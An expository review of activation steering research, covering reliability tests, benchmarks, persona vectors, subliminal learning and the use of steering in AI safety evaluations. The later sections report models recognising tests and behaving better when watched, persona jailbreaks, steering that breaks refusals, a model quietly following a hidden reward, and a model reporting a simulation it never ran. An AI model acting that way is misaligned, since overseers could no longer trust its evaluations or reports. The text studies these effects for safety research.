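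Researchers still question how dependable steering is, even though it has become a default baseline. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) call steering vectors promising but say it is still poorly understood how widely they work in practice. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe existing methods as "remarkably brittle", because small choices in how the vector is computed can make a concept seem either easy or impossible to steer.

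Users outside research report something similar. In *Activation Steering in 2026*, a guide on a personal blog, Mitra calls steering vectors both the most underrated and the most oversold tool for people who work with language models. Mitra recommends them for refusal, sentiment and formality, and warns against using them for factual recall or complex reasoning. Free software had made vectors easy to try, but users still had to test for themselves whether they worked.

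## What systematic tests found

Most early papers on steering reported average effects, which can look good even when a vector fails on many inputs. Suppose we steer a model on 100 questions. The score for the intended answer rises by 3 points on 55 of them and falls by 1 point on the other 45. The average change is

(55 × 3 − 45 × 1) / 100 = 1.2

The vector has a 45% chance of pushing the model the wrong way on any one question. The average still looks like a success because it is the same as for a vector that raises every score by 1.2.

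### Inputs that move the wrong way

In July 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues, a group based mainly at University College London, published *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, the first broad check of individual inputs. They applied CAA to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the datasets are about a model's persona, for example whether it believes humans are watching it. The others include the CAA project's questions about sycophancy, truthfulness and AI risk. The group tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which the CAA project had also used, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, a larger model from another developer.

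For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of the coefficient raises the difference in scores by 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

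Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets these made up almost half. For some behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards, the questions fell into two clusters, so the average described neither well.

The answer format caused part of the variation between questions. The answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B, but the vectors still worked better towards one letter than the other. That letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about self-awareness. The format explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

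Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The group then applied the vectors under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well before mostly still did, more consistently in Llama (correlation 0.89) than in Qwen (0.69). They transferred somewhat worse when the new prompt had changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a problem because people usually want steering to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

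The study covers only two models and multiple-choice questions. It also adds the vector at a single position, whereas the CAA project added it at every position after the prompt. The share of inputs for which steering has the opposite of the intended effect could therefore differ when a model writes freely.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Joschka Braun, a master's student in Tübingen, looked for warning signs in the data that people use to build a vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis published online in February 2026, tested CAA on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun measured how closely the activation differences from individual contrast pairs agree with their average, the steering vector, using cosine similarity:

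cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 again means that two vectors point the same way.

Suppose two contrast pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), and its cosine with either difference is 9 / (√10 × 3), or 0.95. Now suppose the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The average is (1, 0), and its cosine with either difference is 1 / √10, or 0.32. The two averages point in the same direction, so a user who looked only at the averages would see no reason to trust one more than the other.

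Braun found that datasets with higher cosines gave more reliable steering. Low agreement can come from noise, which more pairs will cancel out. It can also arise because different inputs need different directions. If half of the inputs need to move along (1, 3) and the other half along (1, −3), the average, (1, 0), suits neither half, however many pairs we collect. Braun favours this second explanation and argues that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The correlation across datasets doesn't prove this explanation, but the explanation fits the two clusters that Tan's group saw.

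The second predictor was how well the steering direction separates positive examples from negative ones, a measure similar to the one Hundia's group later used to choose a layer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a workshop paper by Braun and four co-authors, had already reported both predictors. Both are useful because a user can check them before generating any text, using the activations already collected to build the vector.

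Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to help much when a behaviour is hard to steer.

Another option is to add a vector that depends on the current activation, instead of the same vector for every input. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tested this on a small artificial classification task. The method worked better than a fixed vector when the required change was complex, but needed more data when the change was easy.

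### AxBench

In *AxBench* (January 2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford compared a dozen ways to control a model. They used the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model, and steered each at two layers, testing 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from automatic labels for the directions in Google's sparse autoencoders.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and Gemma, the model being steered, wrote 72 ordinary ones. Each steering method could use these examples to find its vector. Gemma then responded to ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. The group used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to score the result.

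A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets a score of 1.5, but if any of the three ratings is 0, the score is 0. A fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore gets 0, and so does an answer that becomes incoherent by repeating "bridge".

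A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in text. A method's score is the probability that it gives a higher reading to a text containing the concept than to a text without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns edits to activations) | 0.741 | Not tested |
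| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | Not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using its labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.105 | 0.652 |
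| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained to produce the example answers | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. The mean difference detected concepts as well as any other method, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. It scored about 0.24 on both the smaller and larger models, while prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07. The linear probe is the clearest evidence that detecting a concept and causing it are different problems, since its direction was nearly the best for detection but nearly the worst for steering.

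Some features of the test favoured prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that developers train chat models to follow instructions, although they accept that this matters little to someone who just wants the best result. The mean difference was also at a disadvantage because its positive and negative examples came from different instructions and different writers, so the vector would include any consistent difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. Linear artificial tomography, which paired examples at random in this test, had the same problem. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about tools like repeng, which pair opposed prompts.

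The mean difference still did badly in a later benchmark that removed its earlier disadvantage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built vectors from matched pairs, in which both answers respond to the same instruction. In one test on the 2B model, the mean difference raised the concept score by 0.31, while prompting raised it by 0.96.

Wu's group acknowledged that poor automatic labels partly explained the sparse autoencoders' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen chose and labelled directions using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the strength for each one. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA's AxBench score but trailed prompting. They kept only the best-matching directions, so they did not rerun the test on the original 500 concepts.

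### Trained vectors catch up

By May 2025, many of the Stanford researchers had an improved method, RePS, which they introduced in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). RePS learns a vector from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, and removing that direction from the model makes it less likely than the other.

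At layer 20 of the 9B model, RePS closed about 59% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. Much of the improvement came from more careful training. In AxBench, a vector trained only to produce the example answers had scored 0.024 at this layer. A vector trained with the same basic objective scored 0.788 after the group varied its strength during training and searched through more settings. RePS raised the score to 0.892. A poor benchmark result can therefore reflect poor tuning as well as a weak method.

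Two later methods overtook prompting on AxBench. In HyperSteer, a second network writes a vector from a description of the concept. The other, from *Steer Like the LLM*, learns to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. Since a prompt's effect varies from token to token, the method computes a separate strength for each one:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength that the user sets, and training finds z, w and b. The best version does this at every layer. These are the AxBench scores at layer 20:

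| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating prompts at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The imitation method also beat prompting at bringing out character traits such as sycophancy in all three models tested. The mean difference scored only 29 to 35 out of 100 for these traits when its text had to be as coherent as the prompted text, compared with 72 to 96 for prompting. Bas and Novak found that steering slightly beat prompting on personality traits, and the requirement for equal coherence may partly explain why their result was so much better. On formatting instructions, such as how many sections to write, prompting usually beat the imitation method, but combining a prompt with steering worked better than the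 prompt alone.

A method can score higher on AxBench and still damage the model in other ways. Yang's group compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and measured side effects in areas such as mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. They combined eleven of these measures with equal weight. Every steering method that brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting also did more damage. In the 2B model, the imitation method raised the concept score by 1.31 and reduced relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and reduced relevance by 0.11. Someone who needs a very strong effect might accept the extra damage.

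The group also tried the vectors on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of the improvement it had shown in English, the imitation method kept 92%, and the mean difference kept 46%. The concept usually still appeared, but the answers became less relevant and often less fluent.

These trained methods need training examples and backward passes, so they lose part of steering's original appeal. Steering doesn't clearly use less computation than prompting at run time either. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens.

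Steering did better than prompting when users tried to override the instructions. The RePS group told models to avoid certain outputs, then had the user ask them to ignore that rule. On the 27B version of Gemma 3, a vector that suppressed the output scored 0.73 out of 2, and a system prompt scored at most 0.28. When users didn't try to override the rule, prompting suppressed concepts better. A user's message can tell the model to ignore a prompt, but it can't directly remove a vector that the operator adds.

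### How far a vector can be pushed

Some of the researchers behind these reliability tests had warned about side effects before AxBench. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) wrote that steering tended to make models worse in all of their projects, often by a lot. Many papers didn't measure this, or measured it in ways that understated it. Braun and colleagues recommended showing examples of failure and running small versions of standard tests on the steered model.

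A study from November 2026 turns that advice into a procedure. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and the seven behaviours from the original project. Raj first chose the layer that moved the behaviour most. Next came the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the loss on each of three general tests within a budget ε:

lower confidence limit of the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

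The tests covered academic knowledge, science questions and common sense, and scores were allowed to drop by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, depending on the limit being tried. Raj then fixed the settings and tried them on new questions. A setting passed if it still shifted the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the limit on all three tests.

| Budget | Settings that survived |
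|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour carried over well from the old questions to the new ones (rank correlation 0.945), but keeping the model's abilities intact was harder.

The figure for the 1-point budget probably makes steering look worse than it is. Two of the three tests used 1,500 new questions. If steering made 3% of the model's answers right and another 3% wrong, accuracy would stay the same, but chance variation would put the lower confidence limit more than 1 point below zero, and the setting would fail. The 3-point budget is a fairer test, and about a quarter of the settings failed that too.

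CAA vectors moved behaviour much more than random vectors of the same length or vectors built from shuffled labels, so the effects depended on the behaviour's direction. But settings that passed the three tests could still damage abilities that Raj had not protected, so a developer can limit the harm only for abilities that somebody thinks to test. The effects also carried over unevenly to free writing.

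### One vector, four tasks

These results bear on the linear representation hypothesis, the usual explanation for why steering works. John Hewitt of Columbia University directly tested two parts of it: that a larger amount of a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four coefficients such that

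- c_1 v steers the model towards the first task
- c_2 v steers it towards the second
- c_3 v steers it towards the third
- c_4 v steers it towards the fourth

Each coefficient brings out its own task and not the other three. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, Hewitt found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

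Nothing in a network's design rules this out. Many networks contain units that give 0 for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, which we can write as r(x). Three of them can compute

r(c − 1) − 2 r(c − 2) + r(c − 3)

This combination is 0 when c is below 1, rises to 1 at c = 2, and is 0 again from c = 3 onwards. A later layer could use it to respond only to one range of strengths. The smoother units in language models can do much the same.

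Hewitt's result disproves the idea that every direction that steers a model represents a single concept at every strength, though many concepts could still have their own directions. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, but objects to treating linearity as a fact that safety work can depend on.

Gradient descent may have found an artificial vector that the model never uses by itself. Turner's team made a related argument in 2023, that a vector from simple subtraction reveals more about a model than one from a search. Hewitt sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural, notes that trained vectors steer better, and challenges critics to define "natural" precisely. Until somebody defines it, the experiments don't establish how ordinary mean-difference vectors behave. Bas and Novak didn't report one trait turning into another when they increased the coefficient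 on ordinary vectors.

The result about sums has a more immediate use, as a warning to people who mix several vectors in programs such as llama.cpp.

Other tests suggest that a vector can work without revealing how the model represents a concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. This fits Braun's finding that differently worded prompts gave different vectors with similar performance. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts. The direction labelled with the matching concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoder's labels could be at fault, as they partly were in AxBench.

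Tan's group distinguished the predictable effects of small pushes from the full hypothesis, which requires the same direction to work everywhere, including under new prompts. This helps to reconcile these results with the many vectors that do work. Almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance, so small pushes can have predictable effects even in a very non-linear network. The evidence supports treating linearity as an approximation that often holds for moderate pushes on familiar inputs but needs checking in each new case.

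### Whether decentralisation delayed the tests

AxBench came out 20 months after the GPT-2-XL post. In the meantime, each team chose its own behaviours, models and measures, so nobody could rank the methods. The Stanford group criticised earlier benchmarks for covering only a few methods at a small scale, and cited *A Sober Look* in support. A single organisation in charge of steering research could have required a common test much sooner. AxBench relied on sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in 2024, but someone could have compared mean differences with good prompts in 2023, since that comparison didn't require them.

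Criticism of the method appeared before a shared benchmark did. Tan's group published its results seven months after the CAA paper, using one type of data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. The group didn't need permission because the model, the method and most of the questions were already public. The other critics also worked alone or in small, separate groups. Braun was a student using a university's computers, and Raj and Hewitt each published alone. They still built on one another's work; for example, Tan and a colleague from the London group helped Braun write *A Sober Look*. Google DeepMind published its own trial of steering on Gemini at about the same time as AxBench.

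Decentralisation therefore probably delayed a common standard, but there is little sign that it delayed criticism. The most revealing test also needed no new resources. The CAA group must already have had a result for each of its 50 test questions per behaviour to calculate the averages in its paper. Plotting those results individually would have shown whether any moved the wrong way.

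## Persona vectors and steering as a research tool in AI companies

From 2025, researchers in and around AI companies used vectors to monitor models, inspect training data and test models before release. A vector that steers a chatbot for its users has to work on nearly every question. Researchers studying a model can accept more failures if their experiments have good controls, because nobody relies on the steered answers. AxBench had also found mean-difference vectors much better at detecting concepts than at steering.

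### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described a way to find one from a description of the trait:

1. The user describes the trait in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes contrasting prompts, which encourage or discourage the trait, and questions that give it a chance to show.
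3. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and each answer gets a score for the trait.
4. The user averages the activations on each side and subtracts one average from the other.

The result is a mean difference, as in CAA, but the first three steps automate much of the work. Unlike in CAA and repeng, the model writes its own answers, and researchers can use the scores to check whether the prompts brought out the trait.

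Chen and colleagues put the vectors to three uses. The first is monitoring. As Zou's group had done for truthfulness, one can measure how far the current activation h lies along the vector v:

reading = (h · v) / |v|

If v is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation of (2, 1) gives a reading of 10/5 = 2, and one of (10, 5) gives 50/5 = 10. Taking a reading requires very little computation and can be done at any token, including before the model starts to answer. But a high reading can be ambiguous, as with Vogel's honesty vector. A model writing dialogue for a villain may give a high reading for malice without having become malicious.

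The same measurement can flag problematic training data. If the answers in a dataset lie far along the sycophancy vector, fine-tuning on them may make the model more sycophantic, so researchers can check the highest-scoring examples first.

The third use, preventative steering, adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning to keep the training from strengthening that trait, then removes the vector afterwards. This sounds backwards, but a simplified example shows why it can work. Suppose fitting the training answers requires a shift of 4 units along the vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 4. If researchers add 3 units throughout training, the weights have to supply only the remaining 1.

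| Shift we add during training | Shift the weights learn, which remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| −3 | 7 |

The last row shows why subtracting the vector during training would backfire. The weights would have to offset the subtraction as well as fit the data, so the model would end up with more of the trait than if it had been trained without steering.

One could instead fine-tune as usual and subtract 4 units whenever the model runs. But then steering affects every answer and can make the text less coherent. With preventative steering, the finished model runs without an added vector.

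The arithmetic assumes that a model learns a trait during fine-tuning mainly as a shift along one direction, and that the vector doesn't interfere with what else the model is meant to learn from the data. Some of the best evidence for the first assumption comes from research on a different problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model, on these numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. This is a practical worry because developers often train models on other models' outputs, and filtering out every mention of owls doesn't stop the student from acquiring the preference.

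*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) argues that the student model learns a steering vector. Blank and Bhatia are at Stanford, and their co-authors include Neel Nanda, who had used vectors to edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board in 2023. The team fine-tuned students from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B with LoRA, each on 10,000 filtered samples, then asked each student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

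They computed two vectors. The teacher's vector is the average change in the original model's activations when a neutral prompt is replaced with one such as "You love cats". The student's vector is the average change in activations from fine-tuning, measured with a neutral prompt before and after. As training went on, the student's activations shifted further in the direction of the teacher's vector. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

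Similar directions could be a coincidence, so Blank and colleagues also intervened at both ends of the process:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Steer the teacher with its vector instead of giving it the prompt | Students still acquire the trait |
| Keep the prompt, but remove the vector while the teacher writes | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The original model shows the trait much more often |
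| Reset the student's activations along its vector to their original values | More than half of the trait disappears |

The second result is the most convincing, since the teacher was still instructed to love cats. The last result suggests that a single vector explains much of the student's behaviour, but perhaps not all of it.

On this account, adding the vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes, in ways that depend on the teacher's weights. A student with the same weights can predict those digits better by learning the vector, so it also picks up the preference for cats. Learning the vector doesn't give a different model this benefit. When the group steered OLMo with its own vectors, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written, which fits the earlier finding that traits rarely pass between different models.

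The account also predicts which traits will transfer. The group tested 16 animals, and students tended to learn a preference for the animals that steering worked well for (correlation 0.75). Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never worked, and its students didn't learn to prefer them either. Steering towards peacocks did work, and students hadn't learned that preference after two passes through the data but had after ten.

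Students learned even random vectors, although these produced no recognisable trait. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the group trained all of a model's weights, and traits passed subliminally only with LoRA. The effect also needed an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the small, consistent signal from the vector. The findings support the reasoning behind preventative steering more clearly for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

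Most demonstrations of subliminal learning have needed tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) explains this by treating the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, meaning that the student has to work back from a noisy effect to its cause. Suppose the teacher's vector has two parts, each of size 1. The first strongly affects which numbers the teacher writes, and the second barely does. From 100 examples, the student might get these signals:

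- first part: 100, give or take 1
- second part: 0.01, give or take 0.01

The error in the second signal looks negligible next to 100. But to recover the size of each part, the student in effect has to divide by how strongly that part affects the numbers, which is 100 for the first and 0.01 for the second:

- first part: 1, give or take 0.01
- second part: 1, give or take 1

The error in the second part is now as large as the part itself. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing this one to 0.1 takes 100 times as much data, or 10,000 examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* tests the explanation with a single training step. Rescaling each direction according to its effect on the outputs made the student's vector much more accurate.

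### The assistant axis

A persona vector describes one trait. In 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared 275 characters, including editors, jesters, oracles and ghosts, in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers told each model to play each character and averaged its activations over many answers.

They then ran principal component analysis on these averages. In all three models, the direction along which the characters varied most ran from roles such as consultant, evaluator and analyst to roles such as ghost, hermit and leviathan. The researchers called it the assistant axis because it closely matched the difference between the mean for the model's normal assistant character and the mean for all the others. The models had a similar axis before they were trained as assistants, with therapists and coaches near the assistant end. Assistant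 training therefore seems to build on human roles that the model had already learned from text.

Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. Pushing them towards the assistant end made them less likely to follow instructions to play a role. Pushing them away from it made them more likely to comply, and some invented human life stories and years of professional experience. When pushed far enough in that direction, they sometimes wrote mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the question.

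The researchers also used the axis for monitoring. They simulated thousands of conversations and measured the model's position on the axis at each turn. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself were among the messages that best predicted drift. In another test, the first message gave the model a character to play and later ones made harmful requests. Models that stayed near the assistant end very rarely complied. Some characters further away complied at substantial rates and others did not, so drift is a warning sign but doesn't by itself mean a model is behaving badly.

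Steering a model towards the assistant end all the time could reduce its abilities, so the researchers developed activation capping, which acts only when the reading leaves its normal range. If a is a vector of length 1 that points towards the assistant end, and τ is the lower limit of the range, we can write this as

h' = h + max(0, τ − h·a) a

With a lower limit of 10, an activation reading of 12 stays the same and a reading of 6 is raised by 4. Because the formula includes this condition, the vector can stay simple.

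Anthropic tested capping on 1,100 persona-based jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm. These jailbreaks try to get round a model's safeguards by assigning it a character such as an "evil AI". Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by roughly half and preserved the models' scores on tests of ability, a good result by the standards of earlier steering methods. However, Raj's results show that such tests detect losses only in the abilities they cover.

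In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening the AI's consciousness. In another, Llama presented itself as a distressed user's romantic companion and later encouraged thoughts of suicide. When the researchers replayed both conversations with capping, the harmful answers disappeared. The replays used the same user messages, but a real person would have responded to the changed answers, so it isn't certain how the conversations would have gone.

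### When a vector does more than intended

Steering is harder to use as an experiment if the vector has unintended effects. One such effect involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in models they had trained to write insecure code.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could cause the same misalignment as fine-tuning on insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences in activations to get a vector. They added this vector to the original model's activations with a coefficient of 3 and gave the model harmful requests in 16 categories. The original model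 almost never gave a coherent, harmful answer, but the steered model did so in every category, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model. The steered model's answers also contained less stray code, which would make them more useful to someone with bad intentions.

Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also made the model more harmful. Similar vectors in other model families had the same effect, though its strength varied a lot with model size and layer. As the steering coefficient rose, misbehaviour first increased, then fell as the text became incoherent.

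It isn't surprising that steering outdid fine-tuning here, since a coefficient of 3 moves the activations at those layers three times as far as fine-tuning did on average. The tests consist of harmful requests, so they mostly measure whether a model still refuses. They don't show that a steered model would cause harm unprompted.

Refusals seem easy to disrupt. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov's group in which even random vectors made models more willing to help with harmful requests. They also cite work by Xiong's group in which vectors for harmless purposes, such as producing a particular data format, made jailbreaks more successful. Researchers disagree about how far such effects spread. Korznikov's group found little carry-over from one kind of harm to another, whereas Dunefsky and Cohan found that a vector for insecure code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions.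 The two teams used different methods to create their vectors, which may explain the disagreement.

Anyone who steers a model and sees more misbehaviour therefore needs to know what an unrelated vector of similar strength would have done.

### Steering as a test before release

AI companies test new models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. These tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better than it would with real users. In 2023, Tristan Hume suggested using steering to make a model reveal a secret. Anthropic later used steering for a related purpose, to see how its models behave when they are less able to recognise a test.

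Anthropic described one such experiment in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report that accompanied the model's release in February 2026. Its researchers built four vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair contrasted a prompt in which the assistant was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with one in which it was just having a conversation. Another pair contrasted fictional and real scenarios. They subtracted each vector at every layer, with a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the model. This was roughly the most they could use without producing broken text.

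They also made control vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These pairs have the same kind of contrast but are unrelated to testing, so they help rule out the general damage that Korznikov's group had seen.

| What Anthropic tested | Effect of suppressing test recognition |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in automated audits, in which another AI plays out a range of scenarios | One of the four vectors moderately increased misbehaviour |
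| Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, and blackmail | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
| Helping to mislead a user, and sycophancy | Scores stayed near zero |
| Practical biology questions, to see whether the model was hiding its ability | No significant change |

The vector from the pair about testing and conversation had an effect, mainly making the model more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same vector also did the most to stop the model from mentioning that it might be in a test. This result and the much smaller effects of the control vectors support the idea that recognising tests had improved the model's behaviour.

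Anthropic gave two explanations. Claude might be more willing to help real users with misuse than the tests had suggested. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test might be one way Claude spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users and the tests would be accurate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the vector removes Claude's suspicion that it is being tested in both cases.

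The near-zero results are also weaker evidence than they look. To check whether the model recognised a test without saying so, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the blackmail test, steering substantially reduced unspoken recognition, but it remained fairly common. The model may therefore have declined to blackmail anyone partly because it still recognised the test.

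In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the company that the model's ability to recognise tests wasn't yet distorting the results much. He expected later Opus models to recognise tests better and mention it less.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using three new vectors that an automated process had created. This time all three moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits, and most of the increase was again help with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Because the vectors and the model were both different, the first result is less likely to have been a quirk of one pair of prompts.

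By June, the company was also using such vectors just to take readings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares readings from audits with readings from real coding sessions. The vectors distinguished real sessions from entirely made-up scenarios, but not from audits based on real sessions. This gave test designers a reason to start from real conversations where possible. But when researchers asked the model to rate how realistic each conversation was, its ratings distinguished the audits based on real sessions from the real sessions to some extent.

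### Checking explanations of activations

Researchers also use steering to check other methods of looking inside models. One such method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to preserve information about the activation, but this doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions often contain invented details.

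The group, all at Anthropic, tested the descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description so that it was about a mouse, a house and cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and subtracted one from the other to get a steering vector Δ. Then they added it at that single position:

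h' = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. When the steering was strong enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd.

A vector derived from text that mentions mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. The group's second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers carried a penalty, and steered with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector. The edit never mentioned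 odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the rule.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the test-recognition vectors from the Opus 4.6 assessment to check whether NLAs can detect test recognition that a model doesn't mention. On six tests, adding the vectors increased how often the NLAs' output mentioned recognition, and subtracting them reduced it. This happened even on ordinary knowledge tests, where Claude had not mentioned being tested.

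On its own, this check is somewhat circular, because the vectors and the NLAs could both be responding to the topic of testing rather than to how the model represents its own situation. Other checks didn't use steering. The NLAs flagged 4% of real coding sessions, but more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. When the group rewrote the questions from 11 tests to sound more realistic, the share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same on all of them. The results of all these checks are consistent, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate.

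NLAs have since replaced vectors for some work. In the Mythos Preview assessment, a vector for test recognition gave noisy readings that agreed only weakly with the NLA's descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a review of model internals in which an AI investigator read conversations with the help of an NLA. In one case the model reported the results of a simulation, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that the model knew it had never run the simulation. Unlike a vector, an NLA can reveal a property that nobody thought of in advance.

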